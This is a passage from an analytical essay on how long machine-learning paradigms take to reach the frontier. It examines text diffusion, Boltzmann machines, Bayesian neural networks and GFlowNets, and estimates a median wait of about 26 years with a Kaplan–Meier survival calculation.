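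When DiffusionGemma writes one token at a time, its scores lie between those of its normal mode and those of Gemma 4, so both the retraining and the parallel writing lowered its scores. Google DeepMind recovered part of the loss with reinforcement learning, which raised the average score on two hard tests by 10 points and increased the number of tokens per run from 5 to nearly 20.

The strongest diffusion language model of late 2026 is Mercury 3, which Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* introduced in October. It is more than 40 times as large as the first Mercury and writes 1,068 tokens per second. In Inception's tests, it outperformed GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, small models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell for their speed and low price, and ran four to eight times as fast. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, quotes Ermon describing it more modestly as "comparable to the Luna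 and Haiku models".

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36 and the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 on the Intelligence Index, which averages tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. A diffusion model that matches Haiku is therefore still more than 20 points behind the leader. The most favourable evidence for Mercury 3 comes from one of its customers, TinyFish AI, which gave it 50 tasks on live websites. Mercury 3 completed half of them, significantly more than GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores 55 on the index. Fifty tasks in one company's own software are too few to overturn the general ranking, but they suggest that the gap depends a great deal on the task.

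Artificial Analysis has also tested earlier versions of Mercury. In July 2026, its *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Mercury 2 as the fastest model, at 939 tokens per second, compared with 436 for the next fastest. For Mercury 2.5, released in September, Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5* gives a speed of 770 tokens per second, the second fastest of 175 models in its class. The model scored 12 on an older version of the index, where the class median was 13. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* had described it as comparable to several companies' low-cost models, which is consistent with an average score but not a leading one.

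Text diffusion first beat autoregressive models on speed in the Mercury measurements of 2025. The margin was large, and speed matters to developers of voice assistants and programming tools. The win depends on the hardware, however, because specialised chips from makers such as Cerebras can also run autoregressive models at more than 1,000 tokens per second. Diffusion has not yet beaten autoregressive models on quality in any test that the wider field treats as important.

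### The cost of training

Diffusion models could score lower simply because fewer people and less money have gone into them. To control for this, Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models on the same text, with networks of the same family, and measured how much more computation a diffusion model needs to predict text as well as an autoregressive one. An earlier study had put the figure at 16 times, and many researchers concluded that training large diffusion models from scratch was hopeless.

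| Diffusion model | Training computation, as a multiple of the autoregressive model's |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, older scoring | 17.8 |
| Whole text at once, exact scoring | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, improved network | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, improved network | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, improved network | 3.0 |

The first two rows describe the same models, scored differently. The older scoring uses the loss above, which averages over random orders of filling in the blanks. In practice, the program first fills in the tokens the model is most confident about, and scoring the models in that order gives better results. The other rows show real improvements. These models write text in blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each block. The improved network also has separate parts for reading the finished text and for filling in the current block.

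The smallest multiples, though, arise partly because shrinking the blocks makes a diffusion model more like an autoregressive one, and with blocks of a single token it would be autoregressive. Smaller blocks also limit how many tokens the model can write per run, and writing many at once was the reason for using diffusion. For blocks of 8 to 32 tokens, which Wang and colleagues consider most useful, the multiple is between about five and eight.

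It is also unclear how well these figures apply to the largest models. The main experiments each used at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, less than a millionth of what leading models use. A few runs with three times as much computation showed the same gap. For the models with the improved network, error fell with additional computation at almost the same rate as for autoregressive models, so the fitted curves don't suggest that greater size alone would close the gap.

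Developers can avoid most of this training by starting from an autoregressive model, as Google DeepMind did when it converted Gemma 4 using less than 10% as many tokens as the original training took. However, this still requires an autoregressive model to start from, and the converted model has so far been worse than the original. Diffusion may gain an advantage if developers run short of text. Wang and colleagues mention two studies in which masked diffusion eventually overtook autoregressive training when both trained repeatedly on the same limited text. A plausible reason is that each pass hides different words, so the network has something new to predict.

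### The strength of the incumbent

In images, diffusion faced an incumbent that had nearly stopped improving. BigGAN-deep dated from September 2018, and its scores were still the ones Dhariwal and Nichol had to beat in May 2021, more than two and a half years later. Its developers at DeepMind had reported that training eventually collapsed, so they had to use a copy of the network saved before that point. A larger training budget was therefore not an easy way to improve it.

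Autoregressive language models are stable to train, improve predictably with more computation and receive most of the industry's money. They are also improving quickly, so a challenger has to improve quickly just to keep the gap from widening. In late October 2026 the highest score on the Intelligence Index was 58. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 62, five points more than its predecessor, and was still behind Claude Fable 5.2.

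In 2025 LLaDA answered 65.9% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, the leading model in 2020, which had more than twenty times as many weights. If autoregressive models had not improved after 2020, text diffusion would have had a clear win on quality four years after its proposal, sooner than the six years that images took. This comparison somewhat favors diffusion, because LLaDA also benefited from five years of improvements in preparing text and training transformers, most of which came from work on autoregressive models.

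The incumbent's strength is only part of the explanation, because noise also suits images better than text. A half-blurred photograph still shows roughly what it depicts, and neighbouring pixels change gradually, while a sentence with half its words missing may be impossible to restore. Text, unlike an image, also has a natural order for an autoregressive model to follow. Wang and colleagues measured the handicap of five to eight times between models with equal budgets, so the incumbent's larger funding cannot explain it. But GANs, the incumbent in images, had serious handicaps too, and if language models had been as hard to scale, the extra computation might have been worthwhile.

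Autoregression, the dominant approach in AI, has since begun to compete with diffusion in image generation, where diffusion took the lead in 2022. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E in ChatGPT with an autoregressive image generator that is part of the GPT-4o language model. The new generator was better at following detailed instructions and at putting legible text into pictures. Diffusion remained in wide use.

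Supporters of text diffusion hope that its speed will lead to better results. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) points out that recent gains have come increasingly from long reasoning and reinforcement learning, both of which require a model to write large amounts of text. A model that writes five times as fast can try five solutions in the time another needs for one, or learn from five times as many attempts. This would give diffusion a supporting role, like the one reinforcement learning has. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the extra attempts have to make up for weaker reasoning in each one. The tutorial also leaves open whether diffusion can ever surpass autoregressive models in intelligence.

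Diffusion for text was proposed in 2021. Counting from the 2015 diffusion model for binary data would add six years, but that model could not handle language. No leading general-purpose model is known to generate text by diffusion, so text diffusion is a censored case: its time to the frontier is still unknown, and only a few years have passed since the proposal. For images, counting the 2020 result on CIFAR-10 as the first win would make that date a year earlier but leave the total time unchanged.

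| Task | Proposal | First win | Frontier use | Years from proposal to frontier use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating images | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 | 7 |
| Writing text | 2021 | 2025 on speed, none on quality by 2026 | none by 2026 | at least 5 |

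## Boltzmann machines, Bayesian neural networks and GFlowNets

Three methods come closer to what Scientist AI would calculate than text diffusion does, because each is meant to assign the right probabilities across a set of possibilities too large to list. Boltzmann machines do this for the joint states of many variables, Bayesian neural networks for the weights of a network, and GFlowNets for objects built step by step, such as molecules or explanations. Boltzmann machines date from 1985, Bayesian neural networks from 1992 and GFlowNets from 2021. None has a lasting place in the leading AI systems.

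The difficulty is that the number of possible combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no variable, so n variables have 2ⁿ joint states. A doctor who describes a patient with 10 yes-or-no facts is choosing among 1,024 combinations. With 30 facts there are about a billion, and with 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Scoring any one combination is usually easy, but to turn scores into probabilities, a program has to divide each score by the total of all of them. For the salty well, that total had only two terms, 0.08 and 0.18. With 300 facts, it has too many terms for any computer to add up.

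### Boltzmann machines

David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski introduced the Boltzmann machine a year before Hinton's paper on backpropagation. It is a network of units that are either on or off. Each connection between two units has a weight w, and each unit has a bias b. Every joint state s has an energy:

E(s) = −(sum of w over connected pairs that are both on) − (sum of b over units that are on)

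A state s has probability e^(−E(s)) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all 2ⁿ states, so states with lower energy are more probable. Suppose one unit stands for "the roads are icy" and has a bias of −1, another stands for "the school is closed" and has a bias of −2, and the weight between them is 2.

| Icy | Closed | Energy | e^(−E) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 1 | 53% |
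| yes | no | 1 | 0.368 | 20% |
| no | yes | 2 | 0.135 | 7% |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.368 | 20% |

With hundreds of units, this table is too large to fill in, so the program samples states instead. It picks a unit, adds the unit's bias to the weights of its connections to units that are on, and switches it on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−total)). If the roads are icy, the school's total is −2 + 2 = 0 and it closes with probability 50%; if they are clear, the total is −2 and the probability is 12%. After many updates, each state turns up about as often as its probability predicts, although the program has never calculated Z. To estimate how likely the school is to close on an icy day, a user keeps the "icy" unit on and counts how often the school is closed.

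Learning also relies on sampling. The program raises a weight if the two units it connects are on together more often in the data than in the program's own samples, and lowers it if less often. If ice and closures coincide on 30% of recorded days but in only 20% of samples, the program raises the weight between them.

Sampling can be extremely slow. If we change the weight to 20 and both biases to −10, "both on" and "both off" are equally likely, but the states with only one unit on have an energy of 10. Starting from "both on", a unit switches off only about once in 22,000 updates. A program that stops after 1,000 updates will probably have sampled only one of the two likely states and will estimate its probability as close to 1. Real data contain many variables that are strongly correlated like this, and training needs new samples every time the weights change.

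### Deep belief networks

The restricted Boltzmann machine, a simpler design that Paul Smolensky described in 1986, made training practical. Its connections run only between a layer of inputs and a layer of hidden units, so a program can update a whole layer at once. Hinton later found that a few updates per training step were often enough. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh stacked several of these machines into a deep belief network. They trained the bottom layer on images, used its hidden units as the input to the next layer, and continued upwards. Backpropagation could then adjust the whole stack using labels.

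The 2006 work gave researchers who had lost interest in deep networks a reason to return to them. The Toronto group used a deep belief network for its 2009 speech result, and the speech networks that overtook hidden Markov models in 2011 still started from weights pretrained in the same way.

Unsupervised pretraining turned out to be unnecessary with enough labelled data. Cireşan's digit recogniser was trained without it in 2010, and AlexNet was trained from random weights in 2012. Speech researchers soon dropped it too, using ReLUs and better-scaled initial weights. Deep belief networks had helped to revive neural networks, but later systems kept backpropagation and dropped the probability model.

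### Averaging over many networks

Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's weights. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior over all possible settings and averages their predictions:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

Here w is a setting of all the weights, and the integral is an average in which better-supported settings count for more. Suppose three settings of a bird-recognition network fit the training photographs equally well. For a clear picture of a robin, they give "robin" probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96, which average 0.96. For a bird unlike any in the training set, they give 0.99, 0.40 and 0.05, which average 0.48. Someone who used only the first setting would see 0.99 and have no sign that the others disagreed.

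Even if each weight could take only two values, AlexNet's 60 million weights would have 2^60,000,000 possible settings. That is too many to check, so Bayesian methods have to approximate the posterior. In 1992 David MacKay did this with a bell curve centered on the weights of a single trained network. In his 1995 thesis, Radford Neal instead sampled settings using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape where probable settings lie in the valleys. The program gives the ball a random push, follows it for many small steps and records where it ends up. Each step requires computing the slope of the error over the entire training set.

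Deep ensembles are an alternative that requires less compute. Developers train the same network several times from different random starting weights and average the predictions. This approach lacks most of the Bayesian theory, but it has been the hardest competitor for Bayesian methods to beat.

### The posterior at full cost

Neal's method required too much computation for modern networks until Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) applied it regardless in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They wanted to know what the posterior predicts when it is approximated as closely as possible. They used 512 of Google's TPU processors and a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step was a full pass through 40,960 images. They drew 870 samples, which took about 61 million passes, and kept 720. If ordinary training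 takes 300 passes, the same computation could have trained about 200,000 networks.

The averaged predictions were more accurate than those of a deep ensemble of 50 networks and gave higher probabilities to the right answers, on both photographs and film reviews. Calibration was about the same as for the other averaging methods. Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether confidence drops on images unlike the training data, by pairing CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures of house numbers. The Bayesian network was less confident about the house number in 88% of pairs and the ensemble in 85%, but a specialised detector correctly identified the house number in 99%.

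When Izmailov and colleagues added noise, blur and other corruptions to the test photographs, the Bayesian network surprisingly did worst of the five methods they compared. Under heavy corruption, even a single ordinary network did better. This is a serious problem for using Bayesian methods for safety, since good uncertainty estimates matter most on unfamiliar inputs. Faster computers would probably not fix it, because the network's predictions were already close to those of an exact calculation. About 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard test of agreement between separate runs. Concentrating the posterior on its most probable settings made the network considerably more robust, but this departs from Bayes' rule.

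### From 2024 to 2026

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, argued that large models made Bayesian deep learning more necessary. They gave two chat assistants the formula for sulphuric acid and asked whether it was osmium tetroxide. Both said yes, one with 100% confidence and the other with 90%. A model with a usable posterior could recognise such cases and pass them to an expert. It could also learn from small datasets and take in new evidence without retraining from scratch.

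They conceded that adoption had been "sluggish" and named computing cost as the main obstacle. If measuring uncertainty costs much more than making an ordinary prediction, they wrote, developers might do better to spend the money on a more accurate model. Their remedies included treating only part of a network as uncertain, building dedicated hardware and writing software that non-specialists could use.

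*The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) reports that sampling now takes about as long as the ordinary training that precedes it, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. The paper collects results from networks of increasing size. In a network with 73 million weights, sampling reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 0.014 to 0.005. The largest network was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, of which 218 million were sampled and the rest fixed. Sampling made this model better at detecting unfamiliar text and slightly worse at predicting English.

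Using the samples still takes a lot of computation, because each one is a separate network that has to make its own prediction. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that an answer can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as one from an ordinary network. They want researchers to compress many samples into a few, and note that the tools for storing and sharing samples hardly exist.

Eight of the researchers behind the 2024 paper also signed a more modest proposal, *Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent*. In it, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) write that making language models themselves fully Bayesian "remains out of reach in realistic systems" and that Bayesian ideas have not yet produced a major breakthrough in training such models. They propose leaving the language models as they are and using a small Bayesian program to control them. For example, the program could track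 the probability that a piece of code will pass its tests, and call another tool only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. That calculation involves a handful of variables, so it avoids the exponential sum.

### GFlowNets

A laboratory looking for new molecules can often test many candidates at once, but only for a few rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to fill a batch with near copies of one high-scoring design, so a small error in the score can make the whole batch useless. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, introduced GFlowNets to find a varied set of good candidates.

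*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) defines the goal of a GFlowNet as generating each object x with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x) is the object's reward and Z is the sum of all rewards. The object could be a dye, which a program builds by choosing a core and then a side chain.

| Core | Side chain | Reward | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | short | 1 | 10% |
| A | long | 3 | 30% |
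| B | short | 4 | 40% |
| B | long | 2 | 20% |

A program that maximised reward would always make the short B dye. To hit the targets, a program can instead choose each part in proportion to an imagined flow of water. If 4 of 10 litres flow to core A and 6 to core B, the program picks A with a probability of 40%. It then picks the long chain with a probability of 75%, so it makes the long A dye 30% of the time.

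In a real problem nobody knows how much should flow down each branch, because that again means adding up countless rewards. The network has to learn it. When there is only one way to build each object, a common objective called trajectory balance takes this form:

loss = (log Z + log P(x) − log R(x))²

P(x) is the probability that the network currently builds x, and Z is an extra number it learns. Suppose Z is 10 and the network builds the short B dye 20% of the time. Then Z × P(x) is 2, half the reward of 4, and the loss is (log 0.5)² = 0.48. Training raises the probability, and with Z at 10 the loss reaches zero at 40%. If the loss is zero for every object, Z must equal the total reward, because the probabilities add up to 1. The network would then have learned the total without adding up the rewards of all the objects.

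In Bayesian inference, the objects are explanations, and the reward for each is its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. The GFlowNet then samples from the posterior, which is why Yoshua Bengio has considered the method for Scientist AI. A GFlowNet does most of its computation during training, whereas a Boltzmann machine has to start sampling afresh for each new question. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) explains the principle with the simpler case of estimating an average over exponentially many terms. Researchers can train a network to predict one random term at a time with a squared-error penalty. As in image diffusion, the penalty is smallest when the network outputs the average.

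A GFlowNet builds every object from scratch, so it also doesn't have to cross the improbable states that trap a Boltzmann machine. But training still has to reach each group of good explanations at least once. If training misses a group, the network will leave that group out, and its probabilities will look no less certain.

### GFlowNets and language models

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applied GFlowNets to text. It treated the reasoning between a question and its answer as a hidden explanation, and used the probability the language model assigned to the whole sequence as the reward. In one test, a model with 6 billion weights, given a calculator that handled two numbers at a time, learned to solve sums from 50 worked solutions and 1,000 questions with answers.

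| Numbers in the sum | Imitation of solutions | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 31% | 95% |
| 4 | 20% | 14% | 75% |
| 5 (none in training) | 13% | 6% | 41% |

The advantage was smaller elsewhere. With 10 labelled examples, the GFlowNet classified sentences from film reviews as fact or opinion with 71% accuracy, against 64% for imitation, but with 50 examples imitation was slightly more accurate. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to go beyond models with 6 billion weights. They warned that the method improves how a model searches its knowledge but not the knowledge itself, so it does not correct miscalibrated beliefs. The result is therefore limited evidence about a system whose main purpose is calibration.

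*FlowRL* (2025) used trajectory balance to train language models on long mathematical reasoning, with a small extra network to estimate Z for each problem. This worked on a model with 7 billion weights, but *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, found that it broke down on larger ones. The language model had already learned from trillions of words, while the extra network started from random weights and had only a few hundred training steps. Its estimates were so poor that replacing them with random numbers did not lower the average score. The estimates also made training unstable. Gradients were over a million in 55 of 421 steps, while with the standard method they never exceeded about 6.

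Liu and colleagues removed the extra network by estimating log Z from the average over the several answers that reinforcement learning already generates for each problem. They compared their method with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Weights in the model | Before training | GRPO | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 23.0% | 32.5% | 40.9% |
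| 30 billion | 74.5% | 75.8% | 78.3% |
| 235 billion | 81.3% | 82.4% | 83.4% |

GFlowRL's training run on a 235-billion-weight model is the largest known test of a GFlowNet objective. GFlowRL's lead over GRPO shrank as models grew, partly because the larger models had fewer mistakes left to correct. It made about an eighth fewer errors than GRPO at 7 billion weights, a tenth fewer at 30 billion and a twentieth fewer at 235 billion. But a shortage of graphics cards ended the largest run after 30 steps, compared with 100 for GRPO, while its scores were still rising.

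GFlowRL is also very different from a Bayesian world model. It is rewarded for correct answers, so it learns to find varied solutions, not to estimate how likely a claim is to be true. Much of its success came from becoming more like the dominant approach, since it starts from a pretrained model and runs on nearly the same software as GRPO. Hu and colleagues noted that, for text, their own GFlowNet objective is equivalent to one from an existing branch of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness as well as high scores.

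### Too costly, or too little tried?

There are two common explanations for why these methods have not yet reached the frontier, and they lead to opposite forecasts. One is that approximating a huge distribution inherently takes a lot of computation. In that case, faster chips will help ordinary networks at least as much, and the gap between the two approaches will persist. The other is that the methods have only lacked people, software and suitable hardware, in which case a well-funded group might close the gap within a few years.

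The history mostly supports the first explanation. Computers became enormously faster after 1985, but ordinary networks benefited more from the extra speed. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) states that Bayesian inference, unlike ordinary training, does not scale to large networks and datasets. Averaging also multiplies the computation needed for every answer, which matters to a company that answers millions of questions a day.

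Supporters of the second explanation can point to problems that eased once someone worked on them. Sampling went from needing 100 times as much compute as training to needing about the same amount, and GFlowNet training stopped diverging when Microsoft removed one faulty component. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, summarises the talks at a November 2024 seminar attended by many of the field's researchers. Yingzhen Li said there that the field had largely ignored designing algorithms to suit the hardware. Li's group had built Bayesian networks that needed fewer operations and less memory than ordinary ones, but these savings had not yet made the networks run faster.

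Other speakers doubted that Bayesian neural networks would offer much benefit, even with unlimited computation. Laurence Aitchison argued that ordinary pretraining is already equivalent to Bayesian averaging, provided that the model sees each piece of text only once. Eric Nalisnick had found no benefit from treating all of a network's weights as uncertain instead of a small part of them. Izmailov's group did the full computation and got worse predictions on damaged photographs, which supports these doubts.

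This third objection, however, applies to probabilities over a network's weights. In one of the seminar's debates, critics said that Bayes' theorem is meant for beliefs about real things, and that weights are too abstract for anyone to have sensible prior beliefs about them. That criticism would not apply to a system that assigns probabilities to statements about the world, though the exponential sum would still be a problem.

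An experiment like the one Wang and colleagues ran on text diffusion could show whether Bayesian models are held back by an inherent need for more computation or by neglect. Researchers would train Bayesian and ordinary models on the same data at several sizes, count the computation used for answering as well as training, and score the probabilities on familiar and unfamiliar questions. If the Bayesian model needed 8 times the computation at the smallest size, 16 times at the next and 32 times at the largest, the extra computation would look inherent. If the multiple fell from 8 to 4 to 2, neglect would be the better explanation. Published comparisons with equal budgets still use tiny networks. In one that Sommer and Rügamer present, the networks had three hidden layers of 16 units each, and a single sampling run matched an ensemble of 35 networks in less time.

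Until someone runs the larger experiment, neglect is a more plausible explanation for GFlowNets than for Bayesian neural networks. Bayesian neural networks have had more than three decades of steady research, so neglect alone is a weak explanation. GFlowNets have had five years, and the largest attempt ran for 30 steps.

### Dates and minimum durations

Deep belief networks briefly reached the frontier in speech recognition, where they set a network's starting weights before backpropagation trained it. This took 6 years from their introduction in 2006, or 27 years from the first Boltzmann machine. A Bayesian world-model system needs to calculate probabilities over many variables, and Boltzmann machines have not yet reached the frontier for that use, so they are a censored case. Bayesian neural networks and GFlowNets are also censored cases, since no company has said that a leading general-purpose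 model depends on either.

| Method and use | Proposal | First win | Frontier use | Years from proposal to frontier use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep belief networks, preparing speech networks | 2006 | 2011 | 2012, dropped within a few years | 6 |
| Boltzmann machines, calculating probabilities | 1985 | none by 2026 | none by 2026 | at least 41 |
| Bayesian neural networks, photographs and text | 1992 | none by 2026 | none by 2026 | at least 34 |
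| GFlowNets, language models | 2021 | none by 2026 | none by 2026 | at least 5 |

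## What the cases show when counted together

Four of the nine paradigms have had a clear first win, and the other five have not. In the table, a plus sign marks a wait that had not ended by 2026.

| Paradigm and task | Proposal | First win | Frontier use | Years to first win | Years to frontier use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machines, sorting documents | 1992 | 1998 | 1998 | 6 | 6 |
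| Diffusion, generating images | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 | 6 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning with neural networks | 1992 | 2013 | 2022 | 21 | 30 |
| Backpropagation, recognising photographs | 1986 | 2012 | 2014 | 26 | 28 |
| Diffusion, writing text | 2021 | none | none | 5+ | 5+ |
| GFlowNets, language models | 2021 | none | none | 5+ | 5+ |
| Gaussian processes | 1996 | none | none | 30+ | 30+ |
| Bayesian neural networks | 1992 | none | none | 34+ | 34+ |
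| Boltzmann machines, calculating probabilities | 1985 | none | none | 41+ | 41+ |

Text diffusion counts as unfinished because its only clear advantage is speed. The extra compute it needs for training also seems to matter in practice, since Wang and colleagues found that models that predicted text better also scored higher on ordinary benchmarks.

### The median wait

The four paradigms that reached the frontier took an average of 14.75 years to do so. If the other five had all reached it in 2026, the average for all nine would be 19.3 years. This is a minimum, because those five have not reached it yet.

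Four of the nine paradigms have reached the frontier, but that share can mislead because two of the nine have had only five years. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before every patient has relapsed. In one trial described by Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) in *Survival Analysis Part I*, 40 of 164 lung cancer patients had no recorded relapse. They warn that the plain share of patients who relapsed can mislead because it ignores how long each patient was observed, and they explain the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

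The Kaplan–Meier method goes through the wins in order of waiting time. At each win, it calculates the share of cases still under observation that remained without a win, and it multiplies these shares together.

1. No case wins in the first five years. Text diffusion and GFlowNets then leave the calculation, because nobody knows what they will do in their sixth year. Seven cases remain.
2. At 6 years, support vector machines and image diffusion win. Five of the seven go on waiting, or 71%.
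3. At 21 years, reinforcement learning wins. Four of the remaining five go on waiting, so the estimate falls to 0.714 × 0.8, or 57%.
4. At 26 years, backpropagation wins. Three of four go on waiting, and the estimate falls to 0.571 × 0.75, or 43%.
5. The last three cases leave at 30, 34 and 41 years without a win, so the estimate stays at 43%.

The median wait is 26 years, the time at which the estimate first drops to half or below. The method gives no mean, because the estimate never reaches zero and the longest waits are unknown. Clark and colleagues note that researchers seldom use the mean for such data because waiting times are usually very skewed.

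With so few cases, the estimates are very imprecise. The standard formula gives a 95% range of 6% to 80% for the share of paradigms that still have not reached the frontier after 26 years. By the same formula, the median wait could be as short as 6 years, and the data don't provide an upper limit for it.

The median also depends on some disputable choices.

| Change to the calculation | Median in years |
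|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| Count to frontier use instead of the first win | 30 |
| Count deep belief networks' 2009 result on speech sounds as a win for Boltzmann machines, at 24 years | 24 |
| Count their 2011 result on telephone calls instead, at 26 years | 26 |
| Count text diffusion as a win, at 4 or 5 years | 26 |
| Leave out reinforcement learning | 26 |
| Date backpropagation from Werbos's 1974 thesis | 38 |

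Two of these changes nearly alter the result. If text diffusion counts as a win, whether for its speed in 2025 or for Inception's 2026 tests against small rival models, an estimated 50.8% of cases would still not have reached the frontier after 21 years. One more early win would make the median 21 years. Leaving out reinforcement learning brings the estimated share still short of the frontier at 26 years to exactly 50%. There is good reason to leave it out, because the Kaplan–Meier method assumes that cases are independent, and reinforcement learning had been held back by a lack of much the same computers and networks as image recognition.

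The method also assumes that the censored cases have the same prospects as the others. Stopping observation in 2026 for every case is consistent with that assumption, but the choice of cases is a problem for it. The successes are in the table because they became famous, and most of the others because they resemble Scientist AI. Gaussian processes, Bayesian neural networks, Boltzmann machines and GFlowNets all assign probabilities to many possibilities, and none has had a first win in a combined 110 years. For the other five cases alone, the median is 6 years.

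Many candidates are missing as well. The transformer had no wait, because the 2017 paper that introduced it also set a record in machine translation. Mixture of experts divides a network into many parts and runs only a few of them for each token. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes one such model, which uses about 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion weights at a time. Wissner-Gross dates the method to 1991 and counts IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, as its breakthrough. Capsule networks, in which groups of units represent an object's position as well as its presence, worked for recognizing digits in 2017 but have not displaced ordinary networks. State-space models keep a running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each token with every earlier one, as a transformer does. They became practical in 2021 but have yet to beat the best transformers on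 overall quality.

Adding these four cases, with waits of 0, 20, at least 9 and at least 5 years, lowers the median to 21. Each of those dates is debatable, and the transformer could be considered an improvement within neural networks rather than a paradigm. Nine hand-picked cases are enough to illustrate the method, but not to establish how quickly paradigms mature.

### What changed before each win

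Four possible causes of the shorter waits also come up repeatedly in the histories: new data, cheaper computing, a repair to the algorithm and a weak incumbent method.

| First win | New data | Cheaper computing | Repair to the algorithm | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machines, 1998 | no | no | soft margin | discarded most of the words |
| Image diffusion, 2021 | no | not the main cause | simpler loss, better network, guidance | a GAN from 2018, unstable in training |
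| Reinforcement learning, 2013 | a collection of Atari games | graphics cards | replay memory, convolutional networks | linear functions of hand-designed features |
| Backpropagation, 2012 | ImageNet | graphics cards | ReLUs, dropout | classifiers using hand-designed features |

The two paradigms that won within six years could use existing data and computers, while the two that took over twenty years had to wait for both. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) credit their win to guidance and to a better network, which they found by testing one change at a time. Their model could match the leading GAN with as few as 25 runs of the network per image, so diffusion's slow image generation had become manageable.

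Mnih and colleagues also needed more than faster hardware. They wondered whether two decades of faster computers would let them go beyond TD-Gammon. But an earlier way of combining Q-learning with a neural network went through all its stored experience at every update, so each update took longer as the store grew. Their method used small random samples, which kept the time per update constant and made it practical to train on millions of frames.

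All four incumbents look weak in retrospect, and for photographs the weakness was measurable. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) gives 25.8% as the best ImageNet error in the contest's first two years. The runner-up to AlexNet in 2012 had 26.2%, so hand-designed features had stopped improving. Nobody had entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012, so some of the final delay may have been reluctance to try them.

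But a list of causes drawn only from successes has the same flaw as an average of only the successes. The unfinished cases had many of the same advantages. Gaussian processes benefited from cheaper computing and Bayesian neural networks from better sampling algorithms, but neither method reached the frontier. From 1996 to 2012, Gaussian processes even had the same weak competitor as AlexNet, hand-designed image features, which AlexNet easily outperformed. None of the four causes was enough by itself, and four successes are too few to show which combination is enough.

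The strength of an incumbent is also hard to judge in advance. Few people would have called support vector machines weak in 2007, when they led in photograph recognition. Improvement over the previous few years is a better sign of strength than the current score. By that test, GANs were vulnerable in 2021, but autoregressive language models are not in 2026.

### Six breakthroughs and their datasets

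Wissner-Gross's essay for Edge gives data most of the credit. Its six cases cover two decades.

| Breakthrough | Main algorithm | Age of algorithm | Main dataset | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | hidden Markov model | 10 | spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles | 3 |
| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google translation, 2005 | statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens from the web and news | 0 |
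| Watson at Jeopardy!, 2011 | mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| GoogLeNet on photographs, 2014 | convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | more than 50 games | 2 |

At the time of the breakthroughs, the algorithms were on average 18.2 years old and the datasets 2.7. Wissner-Gross infers that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often go unused until a large, good dataset appears, and that funding datasets could speed up AI progress about tenfold. On this view, a new paradigm could mature quickly if someone built the right dataset for it.

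The intervals depend heavily on which dates are used. *Introduction to Computer Vision* dates ImageNet to 2009, and AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. With those dates, the algorithm was 23 years old and the dataset 3, instead of 25 and 4. DeepMind's first Atari paper came out in 2013, the same year Wissner-Gross gives for the collection of games, so the dataset's age falls from 2 to 0. Q-learning would then be 21 years old using his date for it, or 24 counting from Watkins's first account in 1989.

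The age of a dataset is even harder to define. Watson's documents count as one year old because IBM had updated them the year before, but they included Wikipedia, which was ten years old. A team that expects a method to work will often collect the data just before using it, so the interval is short even if a lack of data never held the method back. For Deep Blue, the comparison omits the custom chips, which searched about 200 million positions a second and probably improved its play more than the grandmaster games did.

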